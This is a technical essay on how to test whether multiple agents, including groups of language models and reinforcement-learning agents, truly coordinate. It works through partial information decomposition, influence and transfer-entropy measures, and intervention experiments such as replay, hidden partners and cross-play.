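Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights if the coins differ. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, but if you see both, you know. Together the coins carry 1 bit of information about the lamp, and all of it is synergy. If both people instead read the same thermometer, each could report the temperature without the other, so their information would be redundant.

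Partial information decomposition divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target T into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S,

where I is mutual information, U₁ and U₂ are what only one source provides, R is redundancy and S is synergy. Standard information theory supplies two more equations, I(X₁; T) = U₁ + R and I(X₂; T) = U₂ + R. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of one part, usually redundancy, and they disagree about which to use. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the alternatives. Riedl mainly used the original one, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010. For each value of the target, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about that value, and then averages over the values.

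Riedl first subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. The result for agent k in round t is Xₖ,ₜ, and Riedl recorded only whether it was in the upper or lower half of its range. The group's error, Vₜ, is the sum of the guesses minus the target, recorded in the same way. Three tests use these quantities.

*Emergence capacity* is the synergy S between two agents' current positions when the target T is both agents' positions in the next round. Riedl took the median over all pairs.

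The *practical criterion* asks whether the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents do one by one:

S_macro = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

If all ten agents carry the same information, the sum counts it ten times, so redundancy can make the score negative even when there is synergy.

The *triplet measures* are I₃ and G₃. I₃ is the information that three agents' positions together give about the group's next error. G₃ is I₃ minus the information given by the most informative pair among the three. Adding a third agent can never reduce the information, so G₃ can't be negative, and sampling error alone will usually make it positive. G₃ can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with a baseline.

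Agents can show synergy without taking account of one another. Suppose two agents can each guess high or low, and the sum is too high if both guess high and too low otherwise. Each agent responds only to the feedback, guessing low after "too high" and high after "too low", so they keep overshooting together. If their current guesses are independent coin tosses, both will next guess low with probability 1/4 and high with probability 3/4, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about their next guesses. Knowing both current guesses removes all of it, while knowing only one removes 0.31 bits on average. The two agents are in identical positions, so the Williams and Beer definition counts this 0.31 as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy.

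### What the shuffles found

Riedl used two main shuffles. The row shuffle mixes up the ten guesses within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but breaks any lasting roles. The paper's main text describes the column shuffle as a shift in time that disrupts the alignment between agents, but the appendix describes moving short blocks of rounds for all ten agents together. This second procedure keeps guesses from the same round together and mainly breaks the order of the rounds. Beating that baseline shows that one round helps to predict the next, but the two agents in the last example would also beat it.

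Two further baselines in the appendix address this. The first removes steady trends over time from each agent's guesses. The second uses simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint without regard to one another, and a group of them solves the game only when the target happens to divide evenly by the group size. Riedl removed the simulated agents' pattern of behaviour from the real guesses and tested what was left.

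| Test on the GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with emergence capacity significant at 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion, time trends removed | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Emergence capacity in three bins, time trends removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity in three bins, midpoint guessing removed | fails | fails | passes |

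The last two rows come from a check in which Riedl sorted guesses into three bins instead of two, and they point in opposite directions. Riedl relies on the midpoint baseline as the stricter one and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. The midpoint baseline suits the question better because it includes the shared reaction to feedback. But the simulated agents are deterministic, while real agents differ in how they follow the same instruction, so removing the simulated behaviour may not remove those differences. In a separate check on the first ten rounds, the practical criterion was again significant only for the third prompt (p = 0.028).

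Riedl's summary for general readers describes emergence capacity as significantly elevated under the third prompt, but the first row of the table shows the opposite. The main evidence for that prompt is that I₃ was significantly higher than under either of the other prompts, and that more groups contained agents that differed consistently from one another. Riedl concludes that only groups given this prompt combined distinct roles with alignment on the goal. However, G₃, the measure of synergy among three agents, was significantly lower than under the plain prompt.

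Groups that fail at the task can also have a high I₃. Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model whose groups rarely succeeded. I₃ was significant in 15.8% of its groups, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1, because groups that swing regularly between too high and too low are easy to predict. Riedl calls most of this coupling spurious because G₃ was low in those groups. By that reasoning, the rise in I₃ under the third prompt does not by itself establish alignment, especially as G₃ did not rise with it.

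Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so they caused the differences between conditions. But we can't tell from I₃ whether agents began to complement one another or each became steadier. The link with performance is also weak. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014 for the combination). The third prompt's estimated effect on success through synergy was just short of significance (p = 0.053).

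### Six hundred weak results

On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups reached a p-value below 0.05. If no group had any synergy and the test worked properly, about 5% should have done so by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values separately for each prompt, each combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

These two results can both be correct. Riedl used Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all k groups and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. If 200 groups all had a p-value of 0.15, the combined p-value would be below 10⁻²⁰, although no single group came close to significance. A weak effect in most groups would produce this pattern, but so would a baseline that is slightly wrong in the same direction every time. In that case, adding more groups would make the false result look more significant.

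P-values of zero would be another explanation. A single one makes Fisher's total infinite, whatever the other groups' p-values are. Riedl used 200 shuffles in the main analyses. If there were no effect, the b/m formula would give each group a 1 in 201 chance of a zero, and the chance of at least one zero among 600 groups would be about 95%. The paper doesn't specify which formula it used, but the code is public, so anyone can check.

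The share of significant groups is a poor guide to the combined p-value, as the Llama 3.1 8B results show. Of these groups, 3.3% had p-values below 0.05, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1. None of the individual p-values can have been zero, and many groups must have scored lower than their shuffled versions. One would expect such low scores from agents oscillating in sync, because the practical criterion subtracts their shared information ten times.

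The combined test is evidence that the GPT-4.1 groups as a whole differ from the shuffled data. It does not show that any particular group coordinated, and someone investigating a single incident has only one group to test.

### One message to everyone

All ten agents receive the same feedback, which is a common cause of their next guesses. They also share a model and, under the plain prompt, the same instructions to guess the midpoint. The shared feedback, model and instructions would all make the guesses move together even if no agent considered the others.

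The feedback also depends on the guesses. An agent that guesses higher can turn "too low" into "too high" and so change what the other nine do next, much as an agent in Cleanup changes the water. Since agents see only their own guesses and the feedback, they can influence each other during the game only through the feedback. An agent under the third prompt is therefore speculating when it writes about what the others are doing. Qwen3, another model that Riedl tested, sometimes stopped speculating and reasoned that "we must assume others are constant".

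In the earlier example, comparing the agents' actions separately for each state of the signal was enough. That doesn't work when the agents produce the signal themselves. Suppose two agents, A and B, each toss a coin, and a bell rings if at least one coin shows heads. In the rounds when the bell rings, B has heads half the time if A has heads, and always if A has tails. The coins are unconnected, but selecting rounds by the bell makes them look complementary. Sorting the guessing game's rounds by feedback could create the same false pattern.

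*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in the same game and used simpler measures. In some games the feedback also gave the size of the error. A group that corrected its error exactly would have a reaction slope of −1. Human groups averaged −0.77, while language-model groups averaged −1.39, which means the models overshot.

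When groups of 10 to 17 people played with numerical feedback, 19% of players kept the same guess for an entire game, which left fewer people to make the correction. No language-model player did this. People and models received the same kind of feedback, so the feedback alone can't explain the difference. But a player who never changes their guess may be leaving the adjustment to others or may have stopped paying attention, and their guesses look the same in both cases.

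### Why short records exaggerate information

Two agents toss fair coins for two rounds. With probability 1/4, each agent gets one head and one tail. A's result then perfectly predicts B's in the record, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. In all other cases the estimate is 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. Mutual information can't be negative, so no underestimates cancel this error.

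For two unconnected variables with a and b possible values, the average error over N rounds is approximately

(a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

With 20 rounds and two bins, the overestimate is only 0.04 bits for the information between one agent and the group's error. It is 0.25 bits for I₃, where three agents have eight possible combinations of positions, and 0.32 bits for the total information behind emergence capacity. The decomposition would count much of that 0.32 bits as synergy. The practical criterion is too low by about 0.32 bits, because it subtracts ten overestimates from one.

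Riedl reduced the problem by using only two bins, studying pairs and triplets rather than all ten agents, and adding half an observation to every possible combination so that none was empty. For emergence capacity, which has 16 combinations, this adds 8 artificial observations to perhaps 20 real ones. Comparing with shuffled data helps more, because the shuffled record is just as short and contains most of the same error.

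Groups also differ in how long they play, because a game ends when the group succeeds. Records from successful groups are shorter and so more prone to error, while failing groups have more time to develop patterns. Riedl therefore measured synergy over only the first ten rounds when relating it to success. About 23% of groups had finished by then, so Riedl gave more weight to remaining groups that had been likely to finish early.

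### What no shuffle can settle

If nobody recorded the signal in the earlier example, every shuffle will give the same result whether the two agents both followed the signal or one copied the other. Longer records would make the p-value smaller but wouldn't help distinguish the two cases.

Shuffles can also miss coordination. Suppose A always cleans and B always harvests because they learned these roles together. Shifting B's record in time changes nothing, so every shuffled version scores the same as the real one, and the p-value is 1. Swapping the agents' identities at each step would show that their roles are stable, but not whether they learned those roles together.

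## Measuring how much one agent influences another

An investigator who can run the agents' policies, instead of only reading records of past games, can test how agent B's choice would change if agent A acted differently. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) quantified this change in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They designed the measure as a reward for teaching agents to cooperate, but it can also be used to test for influence between existing agents.

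### From probabilities to bits

Let z stand for B's situation, meaning everything it observes and remembers at that moment. B's policy gives the probability p(b | a, z) that B takes action b when A takes action a. Averaging over the actions A might have taken gives

p(b | z) = Σ p(b | a′, z) p(a′ | z),

where the sum runs over all of A's possible actions a′. This is how B would seem to behave to someone who knew B's situation but not what A had done. The influence of A's actual action is the gap between the two distributions:

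c(a) = Σ p(b | a, z) log₂ [p(b | a, z) / p(b | z)],

where the sum runs over B's actions. Statisticians call this gap the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose A cleans the river half the time. B harvests apples with probability 0.9 if A cleans and 0.2 if A doesn't, and otherwise B cleans. On average B harvests with probability 0.55. When A cleans, its influence on B is

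0.9 log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.42 bits,

and when A doesn't clean, it is

0.2 log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.37 bits.

The average is about 0.40 bits. Jaques and colleagues prove that this average always equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in situation z. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so we can't tell from it whether A influenced B or B influenced A. We know the direction here only because B's policy takes A's action as an input.

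The measure also doesn't show what kind of effect A has. If we swap the two probabilities, so that B harvests with probability 0.2 when A cleans and 0.9 when it doesn't, the influence is still 0.40 bits. The agents usually divide the work in the original example, but after the swap they are usually both at the river or both away from it.

The average can also be low when B responds strongly to A. Suppose B responds as in the original example, but A cleans 99% of the time. The average influence falls to about 0.02 bits, because A's action is almost always the expected one. When A stays away, its influence is about 1.9 bits. If A always cleans, the average is zero, however strongly B would react if A stayed away.

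### What has to stay the same

The comparison is causal only if B's situation stays the same while A's action changes. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold fixed both what B observes and the internal state of B's network, which carries its memory of earlier steps. If they left out the memory, A's action could seem to affect B's when both agents were only acting on waste they had seen ten steps earlier. An investigator who left out the shared signal in the earlier example would make the same mistake.

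Because the researchers had built the agents, they could feed B's network the same observation and memory with a different action for A, then record the new probabilities of B's actions. They call this counterfactual reasoning, but it measures how B's probabilities change, not what B would have done in that run if A had acted differently and the random draws had stayed the same.

Agents in Cleanup normally act simultaneously, so Jaques and colleagues changed the game for their first experiment. Some agents chose their actions first, and the others received those choices as input, even when they couldn't see the agents who had made them. Influence could therefore run only from the first group to the second.

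Their third experiment removed this restriction by measuring A's effect on what B does in the next step. Each agent learned a model that predicted the others' next actions, and used it to estimate how those actions would change if it acted differently. The score therefore depends on A's model of B, which may not match how B actually behaves. It also includes any effect that A has on B through the water, because the river can change between the two steps.

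### Rewarding influence in Cleanup

Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of its apples and its influence on the others. The table gives the final collective reward in Cleanup and the result Hughes and colleagues had obtained by penalising inequality.

| Training method | Collective reward in Cleanup |
|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 |
| Penalty for inequality | 275 |
| Influence, with some agents choosing first | 190 |
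| Influence through messages | 166 |
| Influence estimated with a model of the others | 392 |

These figures come from the best settings that a search found for each method. Control agents that could see the others' actions but weren't rewarded for influence did better than agents rewarded only for their own apples, but worse than agents rewarded for influence. Seeing the others' actions therefore didn't account for all of the improvement.

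In one recorded game, a single agent earned rewards for influencing the others. It moved only when it was going to get an apple, while the others wandered about waiting for apples to grow, so an agent that couldn't see the apple could tell from its movement that one had appeared. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

The second agent responded to the first, but we can't tell from the influence score whether it was cooperating or racing for the same apple. In the best setting for this version of Cleanup, the researchers also rewarded agents for being influenced, so they had a reason to react to others even when it brought no apples. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be non-cooperative. In Cleanup, an agent that drives another away with the fining beam has a great deal of influence over it.

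The researchers believe influence through messages is safer because the receiver can ignore a message that doesn't help it, though they note that a sender might gain by lying to a receiver it will never meet again. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, agents that were influenced more by messages also collected more apples in Cleanup (a correlation of 0.67). But a setting that makes agents learn better in general could raise both influence and apple collection.

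An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, so an investigator who samples a few moments from a run could easily miss the influence.

### Transfer entropy

Investigators who have only records often use transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It measures how much A's past helps to predict B's next action once B's own past is known:

T(A → B) = I(B at step t + 1; A up to step t | B up to step t).

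The measure is directional, and it discounts habits that B would have continued anyway. But it measures prediction, so it can indicate a causal influence that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

Suppose a light is randomly on or off at each step. A goes to the river with probability 0.9 if the light is on and 0.1 if it is off. B follows the same rule but responds to the light from the previous step. B's past actions don't help predict its next action, but A's latest action does, because both depend on the same state of the light. The transfer entropy from A to B is 0.32 bits, even though forcing A to go or stay would not change what B does.

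Suppose agent A strictly alternates between cleaning and harvesting, and agent B copies A one step later. B's own past predicts its next action perfectly, so A's past adds nothing and the transfer entropy from A to B is zero. A still influences B, because forcing A to clean twice in a row would make B do the same.

Joseph Lizier and Mikhail Prokopenko drew this distinction between information transfer and causal effect in 2010, and Jaques and colleagues tested a variant of their score that comes from that work. If someone had recorded the light, conditioning on it would correct the first error. The second error can't be corrected from the records because A never did anything unexpected.

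### Whether A could affect B

An agent that always does the same thing in a given situation shows no influence, even if the others would respond to a change. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by asking whether A could affect B from its present position. Their method, SCIC, gives every action of A equal weight, whatever A usually does, and measures

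I(B's next state; A's action | A's current state).

In the example where A cleans 99% of the time, equal weights bring the influence back up from 0.02 to 0.40 bits.

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with two robots. If robot A is close to robot B and in its path, almost anything A does will affect where B can go, but if A is far away, its actions don't affect B for the moment. SCIC rewards agents for reaching positions where they can influence others, on the theory that agents need to be able to affect one another before they can learn to cooperate.

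On simulated tasks such as chasing prey and spreading out over landmarks, agents trained with SCIC generally got higher rewards than those trained with the method of Jaques and colleagues, though the advantage was small when four predators chased the prey. With five predators, Du and colleagues tried a version that drew A's actions from past play instead of weighting them equally, and it did clearly worse. Past play mixes actions from many stages of training, so an action may be linked to an outcome only because both were common at the same stage.

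The researchers apply the equal weighting inside a model of how states change, which they train on recorded play. They don't make A act at random in the game itself, so errors in the model cause errors in the estimated influence.

SCIC is less suitable for deciding whether coordination took place. A high score shows that A could have affected B, but A may never have done so. SCIC also measures B's next state rather than B's choice, so a robot that blocks another scores highly even though this is only physical interference.

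All the measures so far cover only a step or two, but apples in Cleanup may take much longer to grow back after an agent cleans. MAGIC, a method from 2026, follows effects over several steps and counts only those that help with the task, so it would include the benefit of cleaning and exclude pure obstruction. It would not show that B had adjusted to A, because A's cleaning gets B more apples even if B never notices A.

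### Neighbours that see the same things

Nearby agents may look important only because they observe similar things, according to 2025 work on causal mean-field learning. A score that falls with distance may therefore not be measuring real influence, even though influence should be stronger between agents that are close together, as with the two robots. Which neighbours really affect an agent matters a great deal in mean-field learning, because each agent treats the many agents around it as a single average neighbour.

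In the original Cleanup, each agent sees a 15-by-15 window, so two agents in the same row share 80% of their view when they are three squares apart and none of it when they are 15 apart. When an apple appears between two close agents, A and B, both turn towards it. If the investigator recorded only how dirty the river was, A's turn will help to predict B's, and will help less as the agents move apart, just as it would if A really influenced B.

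Holding B's full observation fixed or forcing A's action prevents the effects of a shared environment from being mistaken for A's influence on B. Controlling for a rough summary of the surroundings does not, and in a large system that is often all that is available.

### Messages that nobody heeds

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that checking whether agents' messages match their actions can be badly misleading. They distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what the receiver does.

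Pairs of agents learned to play simple games in which each agent picks one of two, four or eight actions and a table gives both agents' payoffs. Both agents could see the table, which changed at random every round. Before acting, each agent sent one message to the other, and sending it did not affect the payoffs. The messages predicted the sender's next action. In the two-action games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.187, compared with 0.001 when agents sent random messages. A researcher would probably have concluded from these results that the agents were announcing their plans.

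Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The random messages told the receiver nothing about the sender's plans, so training did not reward the sender for writing informative ones. The table shows how closely the sender's original messages still matched its action.

| Training set-up | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
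|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages replaced before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The messages matched the actions because of how the agents were designed. A single network produced both, and to choose an action it had to sort situations by the best action to take. The message output used the same sorted information, so the messages lined up with the actions even when the message output hadn't been trained. Most of the match disappeared when separate networks produced the actions and the messages.

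To test for listening, the researchers changed the message and measured how much the receiver's action probabilities changed, much as Jaques and colleagues had done. The score was within 2% of the no-effect value in 89.3% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games. That value is the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, about 1.386 in the smallest games, so an average score of 1.408 does not indicate strong influence. The receivers had little need of the messages because they could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoff tables.

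The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) likewise concludes that informative messages don't guarantee communication, because the receiver may be ignoring them. But showing that a message has some effect doesn't prove communication either. Under the formal definition that Lowe and colleagues use, an agent listens if at least one message makes it behave differently than a blank input would. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this "a relatively weak demand", and an agent that is merely confused by an odd message would meet it.

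Lowe and colleagues advise against testing for communication by cutting a trained team's channel. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommend comparing a team trained with the channel to one trained without it. However, the team without messages may do equally well by learning a convention.

They also found a flaw in a simpler score that Jaques and colleagues had proposed, called instantaneous coordination. It is the mutual information between one agent's message or action and the other agent's next action, pooled over all situations. Suppose A cleans or harvests with equal probability, and the river is dirty half the time. B copies A's last action when the river is dirty and does the opposite when it is clean. Within either situation, A's action determines B's, so the mutual information is 1 bit. When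 we pool the two situations, B is equally likely to clean or harvest whatever A did, so the score is zero.

### The pursuit game

Grupen used a score called instantaneous coordination in an instructive case of apparent coordination, which first appeared in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021). Three pursuers chase one evader across a flat area whose opposite edges are joined, so a player who leaves on the left comes back on the right. At every step, each player picks a direction and moves at full speed. The pursuers can't send messages, but each normally sees where everyone is. They all receive 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 for every step without one.

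The evader follows a fixed rule. If pursuer i is at distance rᵢ in direction θᵢ, the evader runs in the direction θ that minimises

U(θ) = Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ).

In other words, imagine an arrow from the evader towards each pursuer, longer for closer pursuers. The evader adds up the arrows and runs the opposite way.

Pursuers that are faster than the evader can catch it by running straight at it. Grupen wanted them to need teamwork, so in the main tests they were slower. Untrained pursuers almost never catch a faster evader, so they have few successes to learn from. Grupen therefore started their training at 1.2 times the evader's speed and lowered this in stages to 0.4. Early in training, each pursuer also gained experience from a simple rule of running straight at the evader. Each then learned separately from its own experience.

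Grupen compared the trained team with four others:

- *Greedy* pursuers run straight at the evader and ignore one another.
- *Pincer* pursuers follow a hand-written rule for surrounding the evader, which uses the positions of all three.
- *Partially sighted* pursuers had the same training as the main team but can't see one another.
- *Random* pursuers move at random.

Greedy pursuers began to fail once they were no faster than the evader. The pincer and partially sighted teams failed at 0.8 times the evader's speed and below, while the fully trained team still succeeded at half its speed. In training, the partially sighted pursuers had learned a convention of fixed roles, with each one always arriving from the same side. This was too rigid for a much faster evader. The fully trained pursuers also had preferred sides but switched when necessary.

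The trained team's instantaneous coordination rose to as much as 0.375 bits per step as the pursuers became slower, while no other team averaged more than 0.15. At low speeds, up to about 30% of the trained team's steps scored above the average for that run, compared with 10% to 15% for the others. Grupen took this as evidence that the trained pursuers were responding to one another's positions.

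But the greedy pursuers' score also rose slightly at low speeds. Their rule doesn't involve teammates, so Grupen had expected their score to stay flat, like that of the random pursuers. Grupen called this "phantom coordination", meaning independent action that the score counts as coordination.

To find the cause, Grupen examined greedy pursuers moving at 0.4 times the evader's speed, too slow to catch it. In one stretch of 60 steps, they happened to form a triangle around the evader. Because the arena's edges are joined, one pursuer could reach the evader by going left or right. The two routes were about equally long, and the pursuer kept switching to whichever became shorter. The other two closed in from above and below. The evader zigzagged in the middle until a gap opened and it escaped. According to Grupen, the score averages over whole runs, so stretches like this one, which look highly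 coordinated, raise the score of pursuers that act independently.

One reason the pursuers' moves were related when the score rose is that all three were chasing the same evader. Its position was a common cause of their directions, and instantaneous coordination doesn't control for it. The greedy team is therefore a better no-coordination baseline than the random team, whose members don't react to the evader.

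Another possible reason follows from the evader's rule. Each pursuer affects where the evader runs, and the evader's position determines where the other greedy pursuers run. So greedy pursuers influence one another, although each ignores the others.

This influence should be strongest when the pursuers form a triangle. Suppose they are evenly spaced around the evader, each at distance 1. The three arrows cancel out, so the evader has no preferred direction. A small change in one pursuer's position can then reverse the evader's course: it runs straight down if the pursuer directly above is at 0.95, and straight up if that pursuer is at 1.05. Once the evader has moved a distance of 0.1, each of the other two pursuers will head in a direction about 10 degrees different from the one it would have taken if the evader had run the opposite way.

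Instantaneous coordination compares only consecutive steps, but one pursuer's influence on the others may take two steps. If all players choose their directions at the same moment, as Grupen's description suggests, a pursuer's move changes the evader's direction one step later and the other pursuers' directions one step after that. The score would still detect this influence if pursuers tend to keep the same direction for several steps, but the published results don't show how much of the rise comes from this influence and how much from chasing the same target.

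If the second explanation is right, forcing one greedy pursuer to change direction would change what the others do. An investigator running this experiment would find real causal influence and could easily report it as coordination. But coordination also requires that the agents' actions fit together because of that influence, and here they didn't. The greedy pursuers never caught the evader at that speed, and their triangle lasted only until the evader found a way out.

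The same doubts apply to the trained team's 0.375 bits, since its members also chased a single evader that ran from all of them. Subtracting the greedy team's score wouldn't correct for this, because the influence that passes through the evader is probably greater for the trained team. A team that is better at surrounding the evader keeps it for longer in the position where each pursuer affects it most. A low score doesn't rule out coordination either. The pincer team scored no higher than 0.15, even though its members adjust to one another at every step by design.

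The stronger evidence that the trained pursuers coordinated is that they succeeded at half the evader's speed, while pursuers trained the same way but unable to see one another failed even at 80% of its speed. Seeing their teammates helped the pursuers, whether they used what they saw to position themselves around the evader or only to predict which way it would run. Either way, each pursuer's behaviour depended on the others'.

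An experimenter could find out more by forcing one pursuer to move in a chosen direction while the evader repeats a recorded path. Greedy teammates would move exactly as before, so if the trained ones changed course, they would be reacting to the pursuer itself.

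## Changing actions, partners and surroundings

An investigator who can rerun the system can force one pursuer off course. They can also remove a partner, replay its recorded actions, hide it or replace it with an unfamiliar agent, or change the surroundings so that the agents have less reason to meet. Each experiment breaks one possible link between the agents, but most also change something else, which can make the results misleading.

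| Experiment | What it isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing one action | Everything that follows from that action | The effect may reach the other agent only through the water. |
| Freezing or removing a partner | The whole difference the partner makes | Its cleaning and its appetite for apples disappear too. |
| Replaying a partner's recorded actions | The partner's responses during the run | The recorded moves stop making sense once the run changes. |
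| Hiding a partner | The use an agent makes of seeing its partner | A trained-in convention survives, and the strange view may upset the agent. |
| Pairing agents from separate training runs | The fit that comes from learning together | Strangers may be less skilled, or may have learned the same convention. |
| Moving starting positions | Routines that work from one position only | The new layout may be harder. |
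| Duplicating a scarce resource | Encounters that only scarcity causes | Agents that really adjusted to each other no longer need to. |

All of these interventions need an undisturbed run for comparison, but two runs of Cleanup differ by chance even without interference. The investigator can average over many runs of each kind or use the same random numbers in both runs. Sharing random numbers takes fewer runs but is easy to get wrong. If the whole game draws from one stream of random numbers and forcing A's action skips a draw, every later number shifts by one place. New waste then appears in different squares, and B may change course for that reason alone. Giving each agent, and the water, its own random number for every step prevents this.

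### Forced actions and missing partners

The most direct test is to force one agent to take an action and see how the other reacts. Economists do this with pricing algorithms by making one of them cut its price. The test works best with actions the agent might have taken anyway. If agent A never enters a certain corner, forcing it there puts agent B in a situation it never saw in training, and B's reaction reveals little about how it behaves in ordinary games.

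If B cleans more once A is gone, it may be reacting only to the dirtier water. Freezing A on the spot keeps its body in B's view and in B's way, but A still stops cleaning and eating. ("Freezing" can also mean that a partner keeps acting but stops learning, which is a different experiment.)

A scripted partner is often more informative than an absent one, because the investigator knows its rule. In Melting Pot's Cleanup tests, Leibo and colleagues put trained agents together with scripted conditional cooperators, which clean only while enough others do, and with scripted groups that take turns. One of these groups cleans first and another eats first. If a trained agent cleans at different times in the two groups, it has adjusted to their schedule or to the water conditions that the schedule produces. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the expanded version of the suite, also has a test with three free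 riders. A good response is for all four trained agents to clean at once, so that more apples grow than the free riders can eat before the cleaners get back.

### Replaying a partner

In a replay, A repeats its recorded actions whatever B does. This keeps A's timing and habits but stops it from responding to B. If B, the starting state and the random numbers are all unchanged, the new run will match the recording exactly, even if A was responding to B in the original run. Replay is therefore useful only when something else changes too.

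The investigator might delay B by ten steps, once with the live A and once with the replayed one. If the two agents' actions soon fit together again in the live run but not in the replayed one, A's responses probably restored the fit.

The delay can make the recording useless. Suppose the recording has A step forward into a square where B now stands. B blocks A, so every later move in the recording starts one square short of where it should. A runs into walls and fires its cleaning beam at bare ground. The pair's score falls because A's routine is broken, and it would fall just as far if A had never looked at B.

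Comparing only the steps before the first blocked move avoids this problem but leaves very short records. Another option is to replay A's positions instead of its moves, as with the evader's recorded path. A then stays on course, but it may pass through B or may clean waste that is no longer there.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) avoids the problem for partners that are still learning. One partner learned from the games it played with the agent under study. The other learned just as actively, but from games in a separate copy of the world, so its actions always suited its current state but its learning did not depend on the agent. In a task where simulated robots flock in wind, live partners helped one learning method much more than another, and replayed partners did not reproduce that difference.

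### Hidden partners and strangers

Hiding A from B tests whether B uses what it sees of A, but it can't detect a convention that B follows without looking at A. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows how well such conventions can work. In the paper's game, each of four agents picks an action and predicts what the others will pick, and the team earns reward for correct predictions. Ordinary agents see their two neighbours' previous actions, while blind agents receive no observations during or after training.

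| Average score | Sighted, with memory | Sighted, no memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents that learned together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two of them replaced by fixed-rule agents | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind teams did nearly as well as the sighted ones because all four agents had settled on predictable actions. Replacing two partners halved the scores and hurt sighted agents as much as blind ones, so the sighted agents had evidently learned to ignore what they saw. But when Tessera and colleagues trained agents from the start with two partners that followed repeating cycles from a random starting point, the agents with sight and memory learned to watch these partners, while the blind agents failed.

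Hiding a partner can also produce a false positive. An agent that always saw its partner in training may behave oddly when the partner vanishes, much as networks do when someone cuts a channel they were trained with. Grupen used a less disruptive method, which leaves the agent's view unchanged and replaces its internal estimate of its partner's position.

Pairing agents from separate training runs can reveal a convention that hiding misses. Suppose that A learned to clean and B to harvest in one run, and the roles were reversed in another. If the runs then swap partners, the first run's A and the second run's B both clean, while theSecond run's A and the first run's B both harvest, so nobody in that pair cleans. All four agents are as capable as before, but their habits don't fit their new partners'.

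*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses this idea to find conventions automatically. It fills a table with the score X_ij that policy i earns with policy j, and treats policies that score well together as having compatible conventions. A convention learned in training should produce high scores for pairs of agents from the same run and low scores for pairs from different runs.

Low scores with strangers can have causes other than a strong convention between the original partners. Luo and Li trained pairs of cooks in Overcooked, a game in which two players make and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. With a standard training method, a cook scored 18.49 with its own partner and 2.99 on average with ten unfamiliar ones. Their other figures imply that the same cook would have scored about 12.8 with those strangers before any training. Two of the ten were competent hand-written programs, and the trained cook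 scored about 52 points lower with them than the untrained cook, which is enough to account for the whole drop from 12.8 to 2.99. With strangers, collisions and blockages rose by 18 percentage points to 28%. Much of the drop probably came from the trained cook getting in the way of partners that could have made and delivered soup without its help.

Luo and Li also swap partners across time, which separates what each agent learned from what only the pair learned. Let J(F, P) be the score of agent F with partner P, and let the subscripts 0 and T mark their policies before and after training. Then

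J(F_T, P_T) − J(F₀, P₀) = [J(F_T, P₀) − J(F₀, P₀)] + [J(F₀, P_T) − J(F₀, P₀)] + joint term,

where the joint term is whatever the two separate gains leave unexplained. In a short navigation task, one method's teams improved by 1.066. But the trained agent did slightly worse with its untrained partner than it had before training, by 0.119, so the partner's own improvement and the joint term account for the entire gain.

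A large joint term can arise without a convention. If a door opens only when two agents push it, training one agent to push has no effect and training both opens the door, but any two agents that can push would open it. Showing a convention also requires testing the trained agents with equally skilled partners they didn't train with.

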